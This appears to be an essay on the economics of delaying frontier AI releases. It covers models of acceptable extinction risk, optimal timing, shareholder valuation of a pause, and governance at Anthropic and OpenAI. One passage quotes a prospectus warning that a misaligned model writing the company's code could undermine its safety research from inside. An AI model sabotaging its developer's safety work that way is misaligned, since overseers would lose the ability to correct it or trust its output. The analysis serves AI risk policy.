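The planner should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which is 10 in this case. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so the ratio today is roughly 6. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money.

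How fast it rises depends on γ, the measure of how quickly extra money loses its usefulness:

- If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), the ratio reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years and carries a 33% risk of extinction.
- If γ is 2, the ratio reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher. That takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk.
- If γ is 3, it takes 2.4 years and carries a 2% risk.

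At a risk of 2% a year, growth divided by risk is 5. This is already below today's ratio, so the planner would never switch the AI on, whichever γ applied.

A second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the start and also lets AI reduce death rates. The table gives the largest extinction risk the planner would accept.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
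|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly raises the limit, because there is a maximum to how well off money can make anyone. Longer lives raise it a great deal, because someone who expects to die of cancer or heart disease can gain more years from a cure than they would expect to lose to an AI catastrophe. Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% risk to humanity is far above the limit if AI only makes people richer, but just within it if AI also halves death rates.

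A planner may do better to wait even when the risk is within the limit. Jones compares using AI with never using it, and notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered. If three months of safety work cut a 20% risk to 15%, a planner who would accept 20% should still prefer the delay unless having AI three months sooner were very valuable.

Economists usually estimate γ from ordinary decisions, such as how much people save. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, warn that applying such utility functions to existential risk is "uncharted territory". The acceptable level of risk also varies from person to person. In Jones's model, the poor should accept more risk than the rich because extra consumption is worth more to them. In slides from August 2025, he suggests that entrepreneurs may not be very risk-averse. If so, the people who run AI companies could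 sincerely favour a gamble that most of the public would reject.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) takes the development of AI as given. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they design safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than average yearly output per person. For 340 million Americans, the total is $34 trillion, more than 2,000 times what a 1% chance of ruin costs Anthropic's shareholders.

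How much a country should spend also depends on how well the spending works. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's output would lower the risk to 0.75%. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, even if future generations are given no weight.

Because nobody knows these inputs, Jones also draws them at random. Across 10 million simulations, the best share of output to spend on reducing the risk averages 8.1%. The share is at least 1% in 65% of simulations and zero in about a third, where the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. If the risk could be as high as 10% instead of 2%, the average rises to 20.7%.

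A one-year postponement might cost society $6.8 trillion, or about 22% of yearly US output. Even if Americans bore all of that loss, the delay would need to lower the risk of extinction by 0.07 percentage points to be as effective as the first 22% of output spent on safety in his baseline. Anthropic's shareholders would lose far less money but would need a reduction of about 9 points.

The difference comes from what each group stands to lose. A delay costs shareholders a substantial part of their stake in the company. It costs the public much more money, but that amount is small compared with the value of their lives.

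### Waiting while people die

The value of life can also be an argument against delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people die every day. The paper considers only people alive today. It assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

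If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Safety work during a delay lowers the risk, but some people die before the launch who would otherwise have been saved. The table shows the delay that maximises life expectancy, without discounting future years. The rows give the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year.

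| Safety progress | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% a year | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% a year | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% a year | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays come when the starting risk is high and safety progress is moderate, because waiting is pointless if progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast.

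Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, this work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system is ready, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause before launch is then 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which for a developer would mean finishing the model on schedule and delaying its deployment.

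The assumptions in Bostrom's paper favour delay more than shareholders' interests do, although Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, reads the paper as an argument for rushing towards superintelligence. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, a one-year delay raises life expectancy in Bostrom's basic model if it lowers that risk by about 2.2 percentage points, whereas shareholders need a reduction of 9.0 points. Discounting future years at 3% and assuming that life after the launch is twice as good raises the model's required reduction to only about 3.5 points. People in the model lose much less from a year's wait than investors do because they die at a rate of 2.5% a year, while investors discount at 10%.

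Even 2.2 points is probably too high for a short delay. In the model, everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, so remaining life averages 40 years. But about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. The current rate is lower than the model's because most people alive today will face their highest risk of death decades from now. At a death rate of 0.75%, a one-year delay would need to lower a 10% risk by only about 0.6 points.

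### Objections to counting only present lives

Haggstrom objects that the paper leaves out future generations, who would never exist after an extinction. Bostrom acknowledges this, and in 2003 he concluded that very long delays can be right if they make extinction less likely. Counting future people too would therefore favour more waiting than the table does, as long as waiting lowers the risk.

Haggstrom also argues that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a gamble. He doubts that many people would risk their lives and everyone else's for a chance to live to 1,000. Calculating average life expectancy cannot settle who has the right to decide. The old and the ill gain more from an early launch than young and healthy people, who can wait longer.

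In an online discussion of the paper, one reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied to another critic that he does not endorse the present-people view as a whole, but regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics. That is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but it means nobody should use the table to set a schedule.

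The paper also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work could move to less careful countries or to the military, or a temporary ban could become permanent. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making progress dangerously sudden once it resumed. Bostrom sees fewer of these problems when a leading developer uses its own lead to pause, because that pause ends by itself once a rival catches up. This kind of pause also costs the developer's shareholders the most.

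### The price of slightly slower progress

Clancy, in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, calculates what Americans would gain if income per person grew by 2.1% instead of 2% for a single year. Growth then returns to normal, but incomes stay 0.1% higher:

1. The extra income is about $90 per person per year. Over 25 working years and 340 million people, it adds up to $765 billion.
2. Medical progress speeds up in proportion and adds 0.005 years, or 1.8 days, to each person's life. At $282,000 per year of life, this is worth $479 billion.

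The total is about $1.2 trillion, and a more detailed model that includes discounting and future population gives the same figure. The method in Clancy's post, which isn't about AI, also applies to a delay in AI. If AI adds a steady 0.1 percentage points to growth and arrives a year late, the country misses one year of the extra growth and stays 0.1% poorer than it would have been. If AI adds half a point, the loss is about $6.2 trillion.

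This estimate counts the gains in wealth and health from progress, but not the chance that a new technology kills people. If each life is valued at $10 million, cutting Americans' risk of death by 0.18 percentage points would be worth the same $6.2 trillion.

That is less than a tenth of the 2.2 points in Bostrom's basic model, mainly because the two calculations assume very different medical benefits. In Clancy's, half a point of extra growth for a year adds nine days to a life, while Bostrom assumes superintelligence would add more than a thousand years. Much more risk is also acceptable in Jones's model when AI cuts death rates. So how much society loses from a delay depends more on how soon AI could cure fatal diseases than on how much it would add to incomes.

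### Market and social discount rates

Shareholders of a risky company might require a return of 10% a year. Governments have less reason to discount later benefits, and commonly use rates of about 2% to 4% a year for public projects.

Suppose AI will bring society benefits of $1 trillion next year, growing by 2% a year forever. The table shows the effect of a one-year delay at two discount rates.

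| | 10% | 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Present value of the benefits | $12.5 trillion | $100 trillion |
| Share lost by waiting a year | 9.1% | 2.9% |
| Amount lost by waiting a year | $1.1 trillion | $2.9 trillion |
| Reduction in a 10% risk of ruin needed to break even | 9.0 points | 2.7 points |

The lower discount rate makes the delay more expensive in dollars, because distant benefits count for more. But it also increases eightfold the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy, so a much smaller reduction in risk is enough to cover the cost of the delay.

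A rate of 3% may be too low, because AI's benefits are uncertain for society too and would be largest in a future where people were already rich and needed them less. A rate of 6% would raise the break-even reduction to 5.4 points.

Low discount rates don't always favour caution. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and γ = 2, putting more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI only makes people richer. If AI also halves death rates, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too.

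### Investors who own a little of everything

An investor who owns shares in the whole market has reason to count some effects that a developer's own valuation omits. If one developer loses customers to another and the investor owns both, the second developer's gain partly offsets the first's loss. When A delays alone in the example, A loses $173 billion, but the two developers together lose $79 billion. An investor with equal stakes in both would bear a share of the combined loss.

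Diversified investors also own companies that an AI catastrophe would damage. Suppose Anthropic makes up 2% of a fund, and there is a 1% chance of an incident that would make Anthropic worthless and reduce the value of every other holding by 20%. The expected loss is 0.22% of the fund. A three-month delay costs 2.4% of Anthropic's value, or 0.05% of the fund. If the delay removed the risk, the fund would avoid an expected loss more than four times the cost of the delay. An investor who owned only Anthropic shares would give up 2.4% to avoid an expected loss of 1%, and should vote against the delay.

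But the fund also owns companies that want to use AI. If the delay lowered the value of its other holdings by 0.17%, the gain would disappear. Chipmakers alone could account for much of that small decline. The S&P 500 fell 0.48% on the first trading day after September's calls for a slowdown, far less than SoftBank, but a loss of that size is a lot of money for a large fund.

Such a fund might prefer a delay that Anthropic's other shareholders oppose, but have too few votes to get one. If it pressed several developers to slow down together, it could face questions under competition law. Its returns still exclude most of what the public would lose. Share prices reflect the profits companies would make from people, so they would hardly reflect the $34 trillion that Americans might pay to avoid a 1% risk of death, even for an investor who owned every company in the country.

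## How developers and investors can price a delay

A board that has to decide on a three-month delay needs one estimate that combines the wait, the lost customers and the change in risk. It can get one in four steps:

1. Value the company without the delay, at one discount rate r and one long-run growth rate g.
2. Value it again with the delay, at the same two rates. Record separately the cash that arrives late, the cash the company misses, and the cash it loses permanently.
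3. Multiply each value by the probability that the company avoids ruin.
4. Repeat the comparison at other values of r and g, then change each remaining assumption until the answer reverses.

### A three-month delay, worked through

Suppose the example developer stops work on its next model for three months to repair weak safeguards. Everything it planned to earn and spend now happens three months later. During the wait it pays out $5 billion more than it takes in, mostly for computing capacity it can't fully use. Rivals also permanently win a few customers, which reduces the developer's cash flows by 1% from the first year with a surplus. With r at 10% and g at 4%, the valuation changes as follows.

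| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Value without the delay | 1,809 |
| Cash postponed | −43 |
| Cash missed during the wait | −5 |
| Cash lost permanently | −18 |
| Value with the delay | 1,743 |

The delay costs $66 billion, or 3.6% of the company's value, before counting any benefit. But if the company faces a 10% chance of ruin soon after the release, and three months of repairs would halve that chance, shareholders would gain $28 billion by waiting. The shares would be worth 0.90 × 1,809 = $1,628 billion on average without the delay and 0.95 × 1,743 = $1,656 billion with it.

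The risk estimate has to match the kind of delay. If a developer delays a model's public release but its own staff continue to use the model, the delay does not reduce the risk from that internal use. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes Anthropic's warning that its models write much of its code and increasingly perform its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work from inside. A developer that delays only the public release should leave this part of the risk unchanged in step 3.

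The next table repeats the comparison at other rates. It gives the shareholders' gain from the delay in billions of dollars.

| | g = 3% | g = 4% | g = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 9% | 35 | 41 | 51 |
| r = 10% | 24 | 28 | 33 |
| r = 11% | 16 | 19 | 22 |

The company's own value more than doubles between the least and the most favourable pair of rates, but the delay pays for itself at all nine. To reverse the answer by changing one assumption at a time, an analyst would have to go this far:

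| Assumption | In the example | Answer reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run growth | 4% | Not even at 0% |
| Discount rate | 10% | Above 15% |
| Net spending during the wait | $5 billion | Above $35 billion |
| Cash flows lost permanently | 1% | Above 2.6% |
| Fall in the probability of ruin | 5 points | Below 3.4 points |

The decision depends on the last two rows, which nobody can estimate well. A 1-in-20 chance of losing 60% of all later cash flows would be enough to change it, because that is an expected loss of 3%. So would a starting risk below 7%, if the repairs still only halved it. These two thresholds are more useful to a board than the $28 billion figure.

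### Three errors

A three-month postponement costs about 2.4% of a company's value. That cost is not negligible, even though changing the long-run growth rate, g, by half a percentage point changes the example developer's terminal value by about 9%, because the uncertainty about g affects the valuations both with and without the delay. If g is 3.5%, the company is worth $1,695 billion without the postponement and $1,655 billion with it. If g is 4.5%, the two values are $1,944 billion and $1,898 billion. An analyst who doesn't know which of these growth rates is right still knows that the delay costs between $40 billion and $46 billion. If the delay itself would change g, the analyst should use a different g in the second valuation and defend it.

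The opposite mistake is to charge the whole terminal value to the delay. Analysts who make it usually start from a true statement, such as that 78% of the company's value depends on its still being a leading developer in ten years, and conclude that the delay puts 78% of the value "at risk". A three-month delay reduces the example developer's discounted terminal value of $1,403 billion by $33 billion. The company would lose all of it only if it earned nothing after year 10. An analyst who thinks the delay might cause that should state a probability. Each percentage point of probability costs $14 billion, so a 5% chance would be a serious objection to the delay, but a 0.1% chance would not.

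The third error is to justify a company's share price with optimistic growth but judge its safety work with cautious growth. It is harder to see because the two assumptions appear in separate documents. Suppose a three-month postponement would lower the probability of ruin by three percentage points, with no other losses. On optimistic assumptions (r at 9%, g at 5%), the postponement costs $59 billion and the reduction in risk is worth about $83 billion. On cautious ones (r at 11%, g at 3%), the cost is $34 billion and the benefit about $40 billion. The delay is worthwhile in both cases. It looks bad only if someone compares the optimistic cost of $59 billion from the investor presentation with the cautious benefit of $40 billion from the safety budget. Advocates of delay can cheat in the other direction by comparing the cautious cost with the optimistic benefit.

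### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's public shareholders can do this calculation, but they can act on it only by selling. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that their Class A shares can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote. A single Class F share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company, carries the other 50.1%. If a majority of the founders can't agree, that share votes in the same proportions as the public does. It disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

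However, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, elects most of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust elects four of seven directors and can stop some company decisions. But loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found in early October that one of the four seats was vacant and that the chief executive broke ties, so the trust's three directors could not have outvoted the other three on a delay that Amodei opposed. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and considers the trustees stronger on general governance than on AI safety.

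Most release decisions would not reach the trust. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), under the Responsible Scaling Policy the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Approval from both the board and the trust is required only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create unavoidable risks. Sharma asks who would settle a disagreement between management, the board and the trust. He recommends that anyone who overrides a pause be required to sign the decision and record the reasons before the release, so that the chief executive can't go ahead first and explain later.

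### What the directors may weigh

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

Public benefit corporation status matters for a fairly narrow range of delays. Directors of an ordinary company can also postpone a release if they believe it protects the company's long-run value, and the worked example would give them a good defence. But if the repairs lowered the probability of ruin by three points instead of five, the delay would cost the example developer's shareholders $7 billion on average. An ordinary board would struggle to justify that loss by pointing to the benefit to everyone else, while a public benefit corporation's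 board may do so openly.

The duty permits such a delay but doesn't require it. Delaware courts accept a balancing decision if the directors are informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgement could have made it. A decision to release would probably meet that test as well. Members of the public can't sue to enforce the balance, but shareholders can if together they own 2% of the company or, when its shares are listed, at least $2 million worth. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, so almost any pension fund could qualify.

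Enforcing the trust's own terms is much harder for outsiders. Sharma reports that to sue, a shareholder or group must have held 10% of the relevant voting power for at least a year and must keep it throughout the lawsuit. A stake of that size would cost roughly $100 billion. Anthropic, the trustees and the founders' company have separate rights to enforce the agreement, but the disputed decision may be the founders' own.

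The seven co-founders also have money at stake, unlike the trustees. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth $19.9 billion at the offer price. A three-month postponement would cost each co-founder about $470 million. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so each would bear about $94 million of that loss and charities would bear the rest.

### OpenAI's equivalent bodies

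OpenAI's business has also been a public benefit corporation since its restructuring in October 2025. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. The foundation's safety and security committee can stop a release. Under OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, directors must consider only the company's mission on safety and security questions.

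Axios considered Anthropic's public benefit status more significant than OpenAI's foundation, and thought it might lead some investors to discount Anthropic's shares. But the written rules give Anthropic's shareholders more protection when directors decide whether to delay a model, because Anthropic's directors must give shareholders' losses some weight, while OpenAI's are supposed to give them none.

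Written rules are weak evidence of what a board would do if a delay were expensive. The July training pause lasted two weeks, according to Kahn (2026), so it was not a hard test. Even if it had delayed all of OpenAI's cash flows by two weeks, it would have cost 0.4% of the company's value, or about $4.6 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

### Pressures towards speed

Amodei said in February that Anthropic was trying to balance its mission against survival (Fortune, 2026). Some of the commercial pressure on the company comes from arrangements it made itself.

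Employees hold much of their wealth in the company's shares, so a delay that lowers the price costs them more than it costs an investor with a diversified fund. Anthropic's employees also hold a special class of voting stock, which has no economic value and which they lose if they join a competitor (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Mowshowitz is right that employees and founders together can overrule the trust, the people with the most money in the company can overrule trustees who have no financial stake in it. Employees might well vote for caution, since many joined because of the company's safety mission and a catastrophe would harm them like anyone else, but the arrangement depends on their voting against their own financial interest.

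A month of delay can cost much more at some times than at others, because existing shareholders lose far more if the delay is announced just before a share sale than just after it. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. As far as outsiders can tell, the targets have no exception for revenue that Anthropic gives up for safety.

Developers also have to order computing power before they know whether the model that will use it will be safe to release. Building and reserving a data centre takes one to two years, according to Fortune. If the model then does badly in safety tests, the developer still has to pay for the computing power on fixed dates, without knowing when it can release the model.

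One of Anthropic's largest contracts would make a delay easier to survive but leave the company with more debt afterwards. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash as rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% while Anthropic is in breach, and each quarter's interest is added to the debt. With all $42 billion outstanding, a three-month delay would add about $0.9 billion of interest but require no cash at the time.

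### What Anthropic says it has given up

Anthropic's record suggests that a developer can sometimes resist these pressures. In a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI on 21 October, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially and made AI safer. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks this delay probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also said that rivals use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it.

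The Mythos delay was four months counting from February, or two months counting from the announcement in April. Delaying all of Anthropic's earnings by four months would have cost 3.1% of its value, or $47 billion at the offer price. That is an upper limit on the cost of the wait itself, because a developer needs some weeks between finishing a model and selling it anyway.

An earlier decision may have cost more. Anthropic had a first version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and held it back for fear of starting an arms race. Amodei called this "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT became the best-known AI product among consumers, so the delay looks more like a lost market position than postponed revenue. No one can know whether an earlier release would have given Claude that position,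 or whether Anthropic would still have built the corporate business that made it so valuable.

These are the chief executive's own accounts, and he gave the second on an investor's podcast. The delays are real, but Anthropic has not published an estimate of what any of them cost. An estimate made before each decision would be better evidence of the company's priorities, because it would show how much the company was willing to lose without knowing the outcome.

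### Ways to make delay cheaper

Sharma advises boards to "fund the pause". He says that before approving a launch, they should ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay, including which computing bills continue, what the company owes its customers, and what happens to cash, forecasts and executives' pay. He treats the 90 days as a stress test whose length matters less than finding out whether using the safeguard would cause a financial crisis.

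More flexible computing contracts would reduce the cash lost during a delay. If the example developer expects to delay once every five years and waste $5 billion each time, the right to suspend payments is worth about $1 billion a year to it. A supplier could sell that right cheaply while chips are scarce, since another customer would take the capacity at once. It would charge much more if the whole industry might pause together and leave the machines idle. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure, so the right to defer even a small share of payments would cover a lot of money. A simpler change would extend the deadline for any revenue target by the length of a safety delay that outside evaluators had confirmed.

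Larger cash reserves protect a developer from having to borrow or sell shares at a bad moment, but they don't reduce the cost of postponement or win back customers. Larger reserves would help OpenAI more than Anthropic, which already has ample cash. Holding the cash costs shareholders little if it earns a fair return, though managers with large reserves may be tempted to spend them on more chips.

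Disclosure would help investors price a delay before it happens. In an interview for Morningstar, Rolfes told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow Anthropic's releases or limit what it earns from its best models. They can't calculate this properly at present because Anthropic has redacted the revenue targets attached to Google's funding. Securities rules allow this for information that a company treats as confidential and considers immaterial. A short delay scenario in the annual report could show how a 90-day delay would affect cash, debt terms and funding targets without revealing the targets themselves. It would fit into the public risk statement that Chakravorti wants alongside the prospectus.

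Such a scenario wouldn't make a delay less expensive, but investors who had already seen the figures would have less reason to panic. It could also make delays easier to recognise. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* asks whether anyone outside Anthropic would notice if the company used its authority to slow its next model. Without a published schedule, a developer can call an ordinary technical problem a safety delay, or quietly shorten a real one.

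Rules that bind every rival help the most, because only they reduce the permanent loss of customers. If the example developer lost no customers for good, a delay would have to lower the probability of ruin by 2.4 percentage points to be worthwhile, rather than 3.4. The rules would also remove the small chance of a much larger loss, which alone can change whether a delay is worthwhile. The developer would still bear the $43 billion cost of postponement.
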